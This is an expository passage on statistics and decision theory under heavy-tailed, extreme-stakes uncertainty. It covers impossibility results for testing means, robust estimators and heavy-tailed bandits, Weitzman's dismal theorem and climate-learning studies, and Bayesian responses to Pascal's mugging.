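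The mean of G is exactly m′. But n observations from G all come from P with probability (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as j grows. The agent's chance of rejecting the claim under P is therefore almost matched, or exceeded, under some distribution with mean m′. The same argument works with m and m′ exchanged, so the highest probability of rejection among distributions with a given mean is the same for every mean. If an agent rejects a mean of zero at most 5% of the time when the mean is zero, it also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the mean is something else. It could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting the claim at random 5% of the time.

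For example, suppose one act always loses 1 unit, and another loses 1 unit except for a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹⁵ units. Their mean payoffs are −1 and about a million. Yet over a million trials, there is a 99.9% chance that the second act will lose 1 unit every time, just like the first.

The lecture notes show how badly this can affect the t-test, the standard textbook test of a mean. The agent divides the sample average by its estimated standard error and concludes that the mean is positive if the result is large enough. Suppose an act loses (1 − p)/p units with small probability p and otherwise gains 1 unit, so its mean is zero. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, all n trials gain 1 unit. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the agent concludes that the mean is positive.

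The agent sees no loss in n trials with probability c when the chance of a loss on each trial is p = 1 − c^(1/n). For 1,000 trials and c = 0.95, p is about 1 in 19,500, and the rare loss is about 19,500 units. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% is then wrong at least 95% of the time. For any fixed p, the agent would see the loss given enough further trials, and the error rate would approach 5%. But for every larger sample, some smaller p causes the same failure.

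The theorem does not require heavy tails in the strict sense. It also applies to the class of distributions with finite variance, and even to the class with all moments finite, because the agent still cannot limit the tail in advance. Confidence intervals fail for the same reason. According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), Bahadur and Savage also proved that any interval for the mean that is always finite has a worst-case error probability of 1.

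A known limit on payoffs in one direction helps bound the mean in that direction. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) points out that an agent that knows the lowest possible payoff can calculate a valid lower limit for the mean, because no unseen disaster can be worse than that payoff. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about betting. Suppose a bet can lose no more than the stake and must not profit on average under any distribution whose mean is zero or less. If the payoffs have no known lower limit, the bet can't profit on average under a distribution with a positive mean either. A known lower limit makes such a profit possible, even if the payoffs have no upper limit.

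An agent facing an extreme-stakes hypothesis usually lacks the limit it needs. To dismiss a promise, it must show that the mean is low, which requires a limit on the possible gain. Dismissing a threat requires a limit on the possible loss. Even a known limit may be too large to help. For example, in the repeated version of the mirror case, offsetting a possible loss of 10¹⁵ units took about 10¹⁵ clean trials.

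A Bayesian agent with integrable payoffs can still estimate the mean, but its prior supplies the part of the estimate that comes from payoffs it has not seen. Two agents whose priors differ only about those payoffs can give very different estimates after the same million observations. Without some limit on the tail, no test of the mean can reliably show which agent is right.

An agent also cannot reliably find out whether the mean is finite, even if it lets the data decide when to stop sampling. In *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?*, Hawkins (1997) proved that no sequential test both stops eventually with probability 1 and gives the right answer with arbitrarily high probability for every continuous distribution of non-negative payoffs.

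Another mixture shows why. Suppose that for some distribution with a finite mean, the agent will very probably stop within n observations and correctly answer "finite". Now suppose each observation also has a chance much smaller than 1/n of coming from a distribution with an infinite mean. The mixture has an infinite mean, but the agent will almost certainly see the same kind of data and wrongly give the same answer.

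### Median-of-means

An agent can learn much more if it knows a limit on the tail, such as a bound on the variance σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n observations is then within σ/√(nδ) of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is weak when δ is small, because a single rare payoff can move the average far from the mean. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that it is still close to the best possible for the plain average when we assume only a finite variance.

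The *median-of-means* estimator does much better. The agent divides its n observations into k blocks of m, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. A huge payoff distorts the average of its own block, but the median changes little unless many blocks contain such payoffs.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with a probability of at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half the blocks are. Since the blocks are independent and each is that far off at most a quarter of the time, the probability that half of them are is at most e^(−k/8). If the agent uses 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, its error is then at most about

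σ √(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose the agent wants no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. It needs 111 blocks, and with 1,000 observations in each, its error is at most 0.063σ. For a plain average of the same 111,000 observations, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only an error below 3σ. The agent has to choose δ in advance, because δ determines the number of blocks.

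The method also works when the variance is infinite, as long as the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where X is a payoff and μ is its mean. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), where n is the number of observations, and Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can improve on this rate. Halving the error takes four times as many observations when ε is 1, eight times as many when ε is 0.5, and 2,048 times as many when ε is 0.1.

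Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, describe a simpler estimator that truncates the data. The agent assumes that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, and it replaces the t-th observation with zero if its absolute value exceeds

(ut / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).

The threshold rises over time, so the agent discards fewer and fewer payoffs. This method achieves the same rate as median-of-means, but only if u is an upper bound. If the agent sets u too low, it may discard the payoffs that determine the mean.

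Bounds of this kind are strong assumptions about extreme payoffs. If the average of X² is at most 100, then payoffs of 10¹⁵ units or more have a total probability of at most 10⁻²⁸, and they add at most 10⁻¹³ units to the mean. An agent that is certain of such a bound has therefore limited the effect of those payoffs before observing anything. If it instead allows that a gain of 10¹⁵ units could occur one time in a million, σ can be as large as 10¹². Median-of-means then needs about 4 × 10²⁶ observations to guarantee an error below 1 unit with the same δ of one in a million.

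The agent cannot avoid this by learning the bound from the same data. It can calculate the median of means without knowing σ, but it won't know how accurate the result is. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) gives an example with two distributions that both produce a payoff of −A almost every time. In the first, a rare large gain raises the mean to zero. In the second, rare gains and losses cancel, so the mean stays at −A, and the variance is only 1. If the other payoffs are rare enough, all n observations will almost certainly be −A in both cases. An interval narrow enough to be informative about the second distribution will then miss the mean of the first, and A can be as large as we like.

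Hammouda and colleagues measure the difficulty of a distribution by a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the variance that comes from payoffs of moderate size. If this number is 0.1, the best possible confidence interval is about as wide as if the agent had a tenth of its observations. The agent has to assume a lower limit for this number, because it can't learn one from the data. The payoffs that cause the trouble need not be very rare. With 200 observations and 95% confidence, they can make up about 1.5% of the population, so a sample would contain three of them on average.

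### Choosing while learning

Estimating payoffs is harder still when the agent has to choose which ones to observe. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoff distributions and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Its *regret* after T rounds is the expected total payoff from always picking the option with the highest mean, minus the agent's own expected total payoff.

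Bubeck and colleagues analysed a strategy that estimates each option's mean with a method such as median-of-means, adds a margin for error, and picks the option with the highest total. If the agent knows a bound on the variance, its regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of T, as it would if the payoffs were bounded. If it knows only a bound on the average of |X|^(1+ε), the regret is still logarithmic in T but includes a factor of (1/Δ)^(1/ε), where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 when ε is 1, and 10 billion when ε is 0.1. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case regret grows like T^(1/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

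Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, worked out how much worse the regret guarantee gets when the bound is unknown, answering most of an open problem they had posed in 2025. With a finite but unknown variance, the best balanced guarantee lets worst-case regret over T rounds grow like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 units of regret instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

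In Genalti and Metelli's strategy, the agent tries the options in turn for about T^(2/3) rounds, then sticks with the one that has the highest median of means. In easy problems, this long trial period leads to more regret than an agent that knew the bound would have, since that agent's regret would be only logarithmic. They prove that an agent that explores less to avoid this extra regret loses some of its protection against options that usually yield little but occasionally yield an enormous amount.

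| ε | Growth of worst-case regret if the agent knows ε and the bound | If it knows only ε | If it knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.50 | T^0.67 | T^0.67 |
| 0.5 | T^0.67 | T^0.75 | T^0.78 |
| 0.1 | T^0.91 | T^0.92 | T^0.94 |

The last column assumes the agent uses the trial period designed for ε = 1. With that trial period, the agent's average regret per round goes to zero for any fixed ε above zero. But no strategy can guarantee a single rate of convergence for all ε above zero, because however many rounds there are, the tail may be too heavy for the agent to identify the best option.

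Later in 2026, Do and Nguyen showed in *Visible Tails* that the agent doesn't need a moment bound if the best option satisfies a different condition. For any set of payoffs with total probability p no greater than some limit q, the part of the mean hidden by leaving them out must be at most a√(pv), where a is a constant and v is approximately the variance of the remaining payoffs. After about 1/p trials, the agent has typically not yet seen the rare payoffs, and √(pv) is roughly the standard error of its average. The condition therefore limits the hidden part of the mean to a fixed multiple of an error that the agent can estimate from the payoffs it has seen.

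Do and Nguyen's strategy requires the agent to know a and q in advance. It then achieves the same rates, up to constant factors, as strategies that use a known moment bound. The condition covers many Pareto distributions that earlier assumptions excluded. But if a and q are unknown, no single strategy has logarithmic regret in every problem that meets the condition for some a and q.

If q is at least one in a billion, the act with a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹⁵ units fails the condition whatever the value of a. Its other payoffs are all −1, so v is zero, while the rare gain adds about a million units to the mean. With a smaller q, the strategy would require the agent to try every option more than a trillion times before choosing between them.

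## Learning about catastrophe risk from limited data

Climate economists face a practical version of this problem when they ask how much people should pay now to protect future generations from a collapse that seems very improbable but that existing data cannot rule out. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that if the collapse could be arbitrarily severe, no finite amount of data will keep it from dominating the decision. He called this result the dismal theorem. Critics have questioned its assumptions, and several economists have tried to measure how much learning helps.

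### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage, and growth is Y = ln C. If Y is −4.6, for example, people will consume 1% as much as they do now. The agent has *power utility*, so the marginal utility of consumption (the value of a little more of it) is C^(−η). If η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, a little extra consumption is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

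Suppose the agent could buy a small amount of extra future consumption and be certain of receiving it. Apart from a discount for time, the highest price it would pay per unit is

E(C^(−η)) = E(e^(−ηY)).

If growth is normally distributed with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this price is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). With η = 2, μ = 0 and s = 0.1, it is 1.02, so the uncertainty raises the price by only 2%.

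Now suppose the agent doesn't know s. It starts with a prior proportional to s^(−k), for some number k, and observes n independent values of growth. Its forecast is an average of normal distributions with different values of s, each weighted by its posterior probability. The forecast density at y is therefore proportional to

∫ s^(−(n+k+1)) e^(−[nv + (y − μ)²]/(2s²)) ds ∝ [nv + (y − μ)²]^(−(n+k)/2),

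where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a normal bell curve near the middle, but far from the middle its density falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)), so it has a heavy, or "fat", tail.

The agent finds the price by multiplying this density by e^(−ηy) and integrating over all y. As y goes to minus infinity, the exponential outgrows any power, so the price is infinite. More data increase n and make the density fall more steeply, but still as a power, so the price stays infinite for every finite n. In effect, each very large value of s is an extreme-stakes hypothesis. The data reduce its probability to roughly s^(−(n+k)), but as s increases, the price it implies, e^(η²s²/2), grows much faster than this probability shrinks.

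The economist John Geweke first described this example in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), which shows that an agent with power utility can end up with no finite expected utility after small changes in the prior or in the distribution of outcomes. Weitzman generalized it to almost any distribution with an unknown scale s. Even if growth had a lower limit for any given s, the agent would not know that limit because they would not know s.

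The infinity comes from collapses far worse than anything people normally call a catastrophe. With n + k = 100, η = 2 and μ = 0, the density multiplied by the marginal utility shrinks as Y falls to about −50, then grows as Y falls further. At Y = −50, a world that consumes $100 trillion a year today would consume about two millionths of a cent a year.

### How much data a floor on consumption requires

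Weitzman did not want his argument to depend on an infinite number, so he added a floor on consumption, D, below which society cannot survive. Marginal utility then can't exceed D^(−η). He tied the floor to a quantity λ, the extra consumption people would demand to accept a small risk of death, divided by the size of the risk. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). Studies of ordinary risks suggest a λ of about 100 times annual consumption, which gives a floor of about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for the end of civilization. A λ of 1,000 gives a floor of about 0.1%.

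With a floor, the result depends on the order in which we take two limits. If we fix the floor and let n go to infinity, expected marginal utility approaches its true value, as Weitzman points out. If we fix n and let the floor go to zero, expected marginal utility goes to infinity, which is the dismal theorem.

We can calculate from his formulas how much data a given floor requires. Let η = 2, μ = 0 and k = 1, and suppose growth in the data has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the number of observations the agent needs before collapses of more than half add less than 0.01 to its expected marginal utility, which would be 1.02 if it knew s.

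| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Highest possible marginal utility | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10²⁴ | 14 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 84 |
| No floor | Unlimited | No number is enough |

Learning is fast here for much the same reason as in the signal example. Each observation raises the power at which the tail falls by one, which greatly reduces the probability of reaching the floor. The number of observations needed therefore grows even more slowly than the logarithm of the highest marginal utility. Weitzman objects that we don't know the floor, so a sceptic can always propose a lower one. But after 84 observations, the sceptic would have to propose a floor below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the objection to matter.

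The model is more worrying when n is very small. Each observation is an independent value of growth over two centuries, and nobody has even one for a planet that has warmed as fast as Weitzman fears. He treats n as a rough measure of what we have learned from data and k as a measure of what we knew beforehand, and he thinks both are low for climate change. He contrasts this with asteroids, where astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, and with genetically modified crops, where evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes. From 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, he put the chance of eventual warming above 20°C at very roughly 1%, about 10,000 times his estimate of the chance of a large asteroid impact within two centuries.

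If a catastrophe is that probable, it can dominate the decision without any infinities. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, total utility is 1,001 − 1/C, which is 1,000 at today's consumption (C = 1) and 0 after a catastrophe that ends civilization. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe therefore lowers expected utility by 5 units. Cutting consumption to one sixth of today's level lowers utility by the same amount, so the agent would give up as much as 83% of its consumption to remove the risk.

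### Objections to the prior and to power utility

The theorem depends on a prior that leaves a good deal of probability on enormous values of s. Weitzman notes that the price can stay finite if the prior falls faster than any power. Gurdip Bakshi and Georgios Skoulakis (2010), cited in Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer's *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (2012), studied the same kind of uncertainty in financial markets and found that its effect on asset prices is negligible if the prior rules out variances above a reasonable limit. Weitzman objects that such proposals replace infinity with a number that may be very large and that depends on a limit nobody knows.

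Both sides have a point, because the price depends heavily on the limit chosen for s. With η = 2 and μ = 0, the price for a given s is e^(2s²). If an agent is certain that s is at most 1, its price can never exceed 7.4, whatever the data show. If it allows s to be as large as 10, the maximum is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. A long record of stock prices may justify a low limit for investors, but there is no comparable record of rapid warming. As with the Bahadur-Savage theorem, data alone can't determine the limit.

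Other critics reject power utility. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck argues that it makes little sense for marginal utility to be unlimited. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a 2021 survey of this literature, Conte and Kelly report that once he limits it, people will sometimes pay more to reduce a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one. They also describe a 2013 paper by Antony Millner that adds a constant to consumption in the utility function, which keeps marginal utility finite even at zero consumption. For constants above 1, the exact value makes little difference to how much people would pay. Some empirical estimates of the constant are far above 1, but others are negative.

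Weitzman's theorem doesn't require exact power utility. The agent's relative risk aversion, which is η for power utility, only has to stay above some positive number as consumption approaches zero. The theorem doesn't apply to Millner's function because its relative risk aversion falls to zero. This assumption seems defensible, but it concerns how people would value extra consumption when they have almost nothing, and there is very little evidence about that.

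### From an infinite price to a decision

The infinite price is for the first small amount of guaranteed future consumption. It falls as the agent buys more, so this does not mean the agent should spend everything it has. Total expected utility can be finite even when the price is infinite. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), for example, expected utility in the future period is expected growth, which is finite after a few observations.

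Larry Karp made a related point in 2009. Suppose the agent can store an amount x of its consumption for the future without loss. Its marginal utility today is then (1 − x)^(−η). Its expected marginal utility in the future is at most x^(−η), because it will have at least x to consume. The agent should stop storing once today's marginal utility is as high as its expected future marginal utility. This happens by the time x reaches ½, so the agent never stores more than half of its consumption.

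Cutting emissions differs from storing consumption because its benefit is uncertain. Conte and Kelly describe a 2014 paper by John Horowitz and Andreas Lange on this difference. The agent won't give up everything today if it has a method that is likely enough to deliver some consumption even in the worst cases. If the method becomes less reliable in those cases, the agent spends more on it and may end up spending everything. In Millner's model, cutting emissions makes the tail thinner. If cuts do this very effectively, a small cut is enough even though the price is infinite, but if they do it poorly, the agent would pay without limit to remove the risk.

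Other economists have imposed physical or economic limits and calculated what people should pay to eliminate the damage. Costello and colleagues (2010) found that people should pay 3–5% of consumption whether warming was capped at 20°C or 50°C. But they assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of GDP, whereas Weitzman thought that 10–20°C might destroy civilization. Newbold and Daigneault (2009) instead set a floor on consumption. They found that people should pay 10% of consumption a year with a floor of 0.5% of today's level, and 99% with a floor of 10⁻⁷.

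The exact figure may not matter for policy, because the available actions are limited. Conte and Kelly note that in DICE, an influential model of the economy and the climate, eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4% of world GDP. If people should pay at least that much, the recommendation is zero emissions, whether the amount they should pay is 10% of GDP or infinite. An agent with few options therefore needs to learn only whether the influence of a catastrophe is above or below the cost of its strongest action.

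### Ordinary observations as evidence against the tail

Weitzman argued that learning about extreme outcomes is inherently slow because we rarely observe them. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, found that ordinary temperatures can also provide evidence about the extremes. Their model is a simplified version of DICE in which a planner chooses investment and emissions each year. The planner is uncertain about the *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This depends on a feedback parameter, f, which determines how much of one year's warming carries over to the next:

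climate sensitivity ≈ 0.97°C / (1 − f).

The planner's prior for f is normal, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. When f equals its mean, the climate sensitivity is 2.76°C. Because the sensitivity grows without limit as f approaches 1, it has a fat tail even though f does not. Each year the planner observes the temperature, which includes random weather variation with a standard deviation of 0.11°C, and updates its beliefs about f using Bayes' rule.

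A higher sensitivity implies a higher temperature next year as well as in the distant future. In the model's starting year, when the planet is 0.73°C warmer than before industrialization, sensitivities of 2.76°C and 4.26°C give forecasts for the next year that differ by about 0.09°C. If the lower value is correct, each year of data at that level of warming favours it over 4.26°C by an average factor of about 1.4, or about 28 after ten years. The factor over a sensitivity of 10°C is about 4 a year, or more than a million after ten years, so the planner rejects 10°C much sooner than 4.26°C.

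The table shows Kelly and Tan's averages over 150 simulations in which the true sensitivity is 2.76°C. Kelly and Tan compare the planner's emissions with those of a planner that knows the true value.

| Year | Probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.26°C | 95% interval for sensitivity | Emissions cut relative to certainty, with learning | Emissions cut relative to certainty, without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
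| 2005 | 16.5% | 0.97–7.09°C | 19% | 38% |
| 2010 | 1.3% | 2.07–3.57°C | 8% | 46% |
| 2015 | 0.02% | 2.39–3.30°C | 4% | 48% |
| 2020 | Below 0.0001% | 2.51–3.19°C | 1% | 48% |

At the start, a planner that can't learn emits 38% less than it would under certainty, as insurance against a high climate sensitivity. A planner that expects to learn emits only 19% less, because it can cut emissions later if the sensitivity turns out to be high. Learning removes about half of the insurance in the first year and nearly all of it within 15 years. Averaged over the prior, it takes about 9 years to reject sensitivities more than 1.5°C above the current estimate with 99% confidence, and about 15 years with 99.9%. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5% takes about 80 years, but by then the remaining uncertainty hardly affects policy.

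Learning is slower when the true climate sensitivity is high. If it is 5°C, rejecting values above 6.5°C with 99.9% confidence takes about 16 years. By then, the planner's emissions are within about 1% of the ideal level, but the planner has already emitted too much and compensates by emitting slightly less than the ideal for about 250 years.

These results are consistent with the dismal theorem. As the sensitivity grows, f gets closer to 1, so sensitivities of 1,000°C and 1,000,000°C give almost identical forecasts for next year. Data therefore reduce the probability of both by almost the same factor, which shrinks the tail without making it thin. Kelly and Tan cut off the distribution at 26.8°C and acknowledge that without a limit on temperature, the planner would still pay an infinite premium to avoid the risk.

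The stakes in Kelly and Tan's model are also fairly mild. At 26.8°C of warming, damage leaves about 12% of output. With their risk aversion of 1.5, a little extra consumption would then be worth about 25 times as much as it would without the damage, compared with up to 10,000 times with Weitzman's 1% floor and η = 2. Learning also helps less when the planner cares more about the future. When they lowered the annual discount rate from about 5% to 3%, learning removed only a quarter of the initial insurance.

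The planner also knows that its climate model is correct, apart from the value of f. Kelly and Tan's model leaves out tipping points and irreversible changes, and including them would make the planner more cautious. Kelly and Tan note that if the climate could shift into a new regime far in the future, present temperatures might reveal little about the shift. A hypothesis that predicts such a shift would make the same predictions as its rivals until the shift occurred, so observing ordinary weather would not reduce its influence on the planner's decisions.

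### When learning is slower

Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2017), in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, studied a similar planner and also found that learning reduces the optimal effort to cut emissions. The more the fat tail would otherwise increase that effort, the more learning reduces it. Because some feedbacks in their model affect temperatures gradually, the uncertainty resolves only partly and relatively slowly. Learning also leaves the planner with less to regret about wrong initial beliefs once the true value emerges.

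It is unclear whether a planner would have time to correct its policy. The economist William Nordhaus has argued that an extreme climate sensitivity would show up in temperatures within about 50 years. Weitzman stressed that the climate can take centuries to respond fully to emissions, so some of the damage may be unavoidable by the time people detect it. Conte and Kelly conclude that corrections are possible in both cases, because fast feedbacks can be detected quickly and slow ones, though they take longer to detect, leave more time to act.

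Collin-Dufresne and colleagues show that learning can reduce uncertainty faster than it reduces the effect of that uncertainty on decisions. They study investors who don't know the economy's long-run growth rate and prefer uncertainty to be resolved early. After 50 years, the typical revision to the investors' estimate of growth is 5.8 times smaller than at the start, but the extra return they demand for holding shares has only halved. The estimate is a martingale, so each revision, though small, changes the forecast for every later year. Uncertainty about the variance of growth drives the dismal theorem, but its effect on these investors fades in less than 20 years. Uncertainty about rare economic disasters lasts far longer because there are few disasters to learn from.

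A disaster can reverse much of what the agent had learned. Conte and Kelly report that the normal distribution that best fits damage from American hurricanes puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that. They estimate that the true distribution has infinite variance. With a fat tail, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the next record. After a flood, homeowners buy more insurance and house prices fall, but prices recover within about four to six years. If losses have a fat tail, it can be reasonable to lower one's estimate of the danger during a quiet period and raise it sharply after a disaster, though this looks irrational if losses are normally distributed and people have centuries of records. The danger's influence on decisions may therefore not stay low.

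### Testing the theorem on climate models

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested whether estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in today's money, have an infinite expectation. They ran each of three models 100,000 times with randomly chosen parameters and used the largest results to estimate the *tail index* α, which corresponds to the tail parameter of a Pareto distribution. A value below 1 implies an infinite expectation.

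With a risk aversion of 1 and a discount of 1% a year for time alone, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α was about 9 for DICE and 3.5 for PAGE, both of which imply a finite mean. For FUND it was 0.62 with extra weight on losses in poor regions and about 1 without it. Raising the discount to 3% increased the FUND estimate to about 3.5 with or without the extra weight, because a higher discount reduces the weight of the distant future, where the worst outcomes lie.

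The models' results differ partly because their builders made different assumptions about damage. In DICE, damage removes a percentage of consumption, so it can never remove all of it. FUND subtracts damage from consumption as an amount, which can reduce consumption to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but it gives each uncertain parameter a minimum and maximum value, which helps keep its tail thin. The test can therefore show which assumptions produce a fat tail in a model, but not whether the real risk has one.

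Anthoff and Tol also analysed 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. They estimated a tail index of about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.3, so they couldn't rule out an infinite mean. In the published version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), they call this "qualified support" for the theorem. But many of the estimates come from the same few models, so they amount to far fewer than 2,786 independent observations of climate damage.

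Even a much larger sample would not settle whether a mean is finite, because Hawkins's theorem rules out a reliable test. An estimate of the tail index assumes that the pattern in the largest results continues beyond them. In FUND, with the 1% discount and extra weight on poor regions, the estimated index was below 1 only when Anthoff and Tol used no more than about the largest 0.5% of the results. With more, it rose above 1, so the same 100,000 runs could suggest either an infinite mean or a finite one.

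## Limits built into the prior or the decision rule

If data cannot limit the tail, the agent must do so through its prior or its decision rule. It needs this limit most when someone else chooses the payoff, because evidence against a claim may then not change the decision.

### Offers that adapt to the agent's probability

In Bostrom's story, the mugger names his final payoff only after Pascal has said how likely the mugger is to keep any promise, however generous. If Pascal answers p, the mugger can offer 100/p happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation whatever p is.

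Suppose Pascal spends a year investigating and finds evidence with a Bayes factor of a billion against the mugger. His probability that the mugger will deliver falls from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻²⁵. If the mugger then raises his offer from 10¹⁸ days to 10²⁷, the expected payoff is unchanged, and Pascal still hands over his wallet.

The mugger's method works because Pascal gives a single probability for promises of every size. He was more careful about money, judging 20,000 livres much less likely to arrive than 100. Let p(u) be the probability that the mugger would keep a promise of u units. If p(u) × u has no upper limit, some offer will always be large enough. If p(u) falls at least as fast as 1/u, the product has an upper limit, and when that limit is below the value of the wallet, no offer will work.

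It isn't obvious why p(u) should fall that fast. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, makes this objection to an earlier proposal, arguing that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any payoff, so the probability depends on whether he has the magic and not on how much he promises. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone who could create 10¹⁸ happy days out of nothing could probably create 10²⁷. A prior that falls in proportion to the payoff therefore needs some other justification.

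### Allowing for errors in one's own estimates

Pascal might protect himself by distrusting his own estimates of tiny probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a conversation between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. Arnauld points out that the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ determines whether the deal is good, and that nobody can reliably estimate probabilities that small. Pascal therefore makes a binding plan for any muggers he meets tomorrow, choosing the one with the highest expected utility given his present probabilities.

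In the simplest version, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they appear, and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random which kind he faces, so the correct probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, the average, whatever he guesses. The mugger then offers a 50% return as calculated from Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses high, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth only 0.75 days in expectation. That is less than the one day he would give up, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses low, the mugger must offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500, so he should plan to accept, even though this mugger seems less trustworthy to him.

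Pascal objects that he should ignore a guess he knows to be worthless. Arnauld agrees, but real estimates are partly informative, so Russell also considers a model in which Pascal's errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Pascal's prior for the correct probability is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates have a standard error of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, after which he would refuse a hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one. Pascal should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500.

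These figures appear to contain a slip. They match a calculation that uses the reciprocal of a variance where the variance itself belongs. If the prior is centred on 10^μ with standard deviation s, and the error has standard deviation t, an estimate of 10^e should become 10^m, where

m = (t²μ + s²e)/(s² + t²) + ½ ln 10 × s²t²/(s² + t²).

The first term is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate. The second arises because the average of a spread of small probabilities depends mostly on the largest ones. With Russell's numbers, estimates below 4 × 10⁻¹², the average probability under Pascal's prior, rise, and estimates above it fall. An estimate of 10⁻¹² rises slightly, to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², while an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ rises by a factor of about 900,000. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ falls by a factor of about 9.

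Russell's main conclusions still hold after the correction. Allowing for error protects Pascal only against muggers who seem unusually honest, and it makes him more willing to deal with the others. The discount is finite for every estimate, so he will still accept a large enough offer.

A finite discount can still matter when nobody is adjusting the payoff to offset it. In Russell's example, a donor chooses between malaria nets for children and a speculative project that might help far more people. If the donor tends to overestimate small probabilities, learning by how much could change the decision.

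### Karnofsky's adjustment

An agent can also distrust the claimed payoff. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was objecting to donors who multiply rough guesses and treat the result as an expected value. He compares the problem to one faced by a beer-rating website, which adds ten imaginary reviews, each with the average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with one five-star review then scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88.

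In his version of Pascal's mugging, the agent's prior for the value of an action is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that the action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the claim by the reciprocals of their variances, 1 and 1/X², so the adjusted value is

(1 × 0 + X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

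For large X this is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a mugger who raises his offer makes it worth less.

The same formula makes large claims very hard to establish when they are true. If n independent estimates all come out at X, with the same rough error, the adjusted value is nX/(X² + n). The agent therefore needs X² estimates, or a million for a claim of 1,000, before it credits the action with half its claimed value. In the signal example, the evidence needed grew only with the logarithm of the stakes.

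The result also depends on the error growing with the claim. If a claim of X has a normal error as large as X, it is very weak evidence, because it favours a true value of X over 0 by a factor of only about 1.65. If the error stays at 1 however large the claim, the adjusted value is X/2, so bigger claims count for more. A comment on *How much do you believe your results* notes that if the quality of charitable projects has a fat-tailed distribution, normal errors barely affect estimates of the best ones. For example, if the prior density falls as 1/x³ and the error is 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks only to about 9.7.

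Even when the error grows with the claim, the adjusted value depends on the tail of the prior. Suppose the prior is symmetric around zero and has Pareto tails with tail parameter α. For a large claim X, the adjusted value still falls in proportion to 1/X if α is above 2. It falls more slowly, as X^(1−α), if α is between 1 and 2, and it grows without limit if α is below 1.

GiveWell adds that the analysis extends to log-normal distributions if we apply it to logarithms, but this changes the conclusion. If the prior and the error have the same spread on the logarithmic scale, a claim of X shrinks to an estimate of roughly the square root of X, so the mugger can again succeed by making a larger claim.

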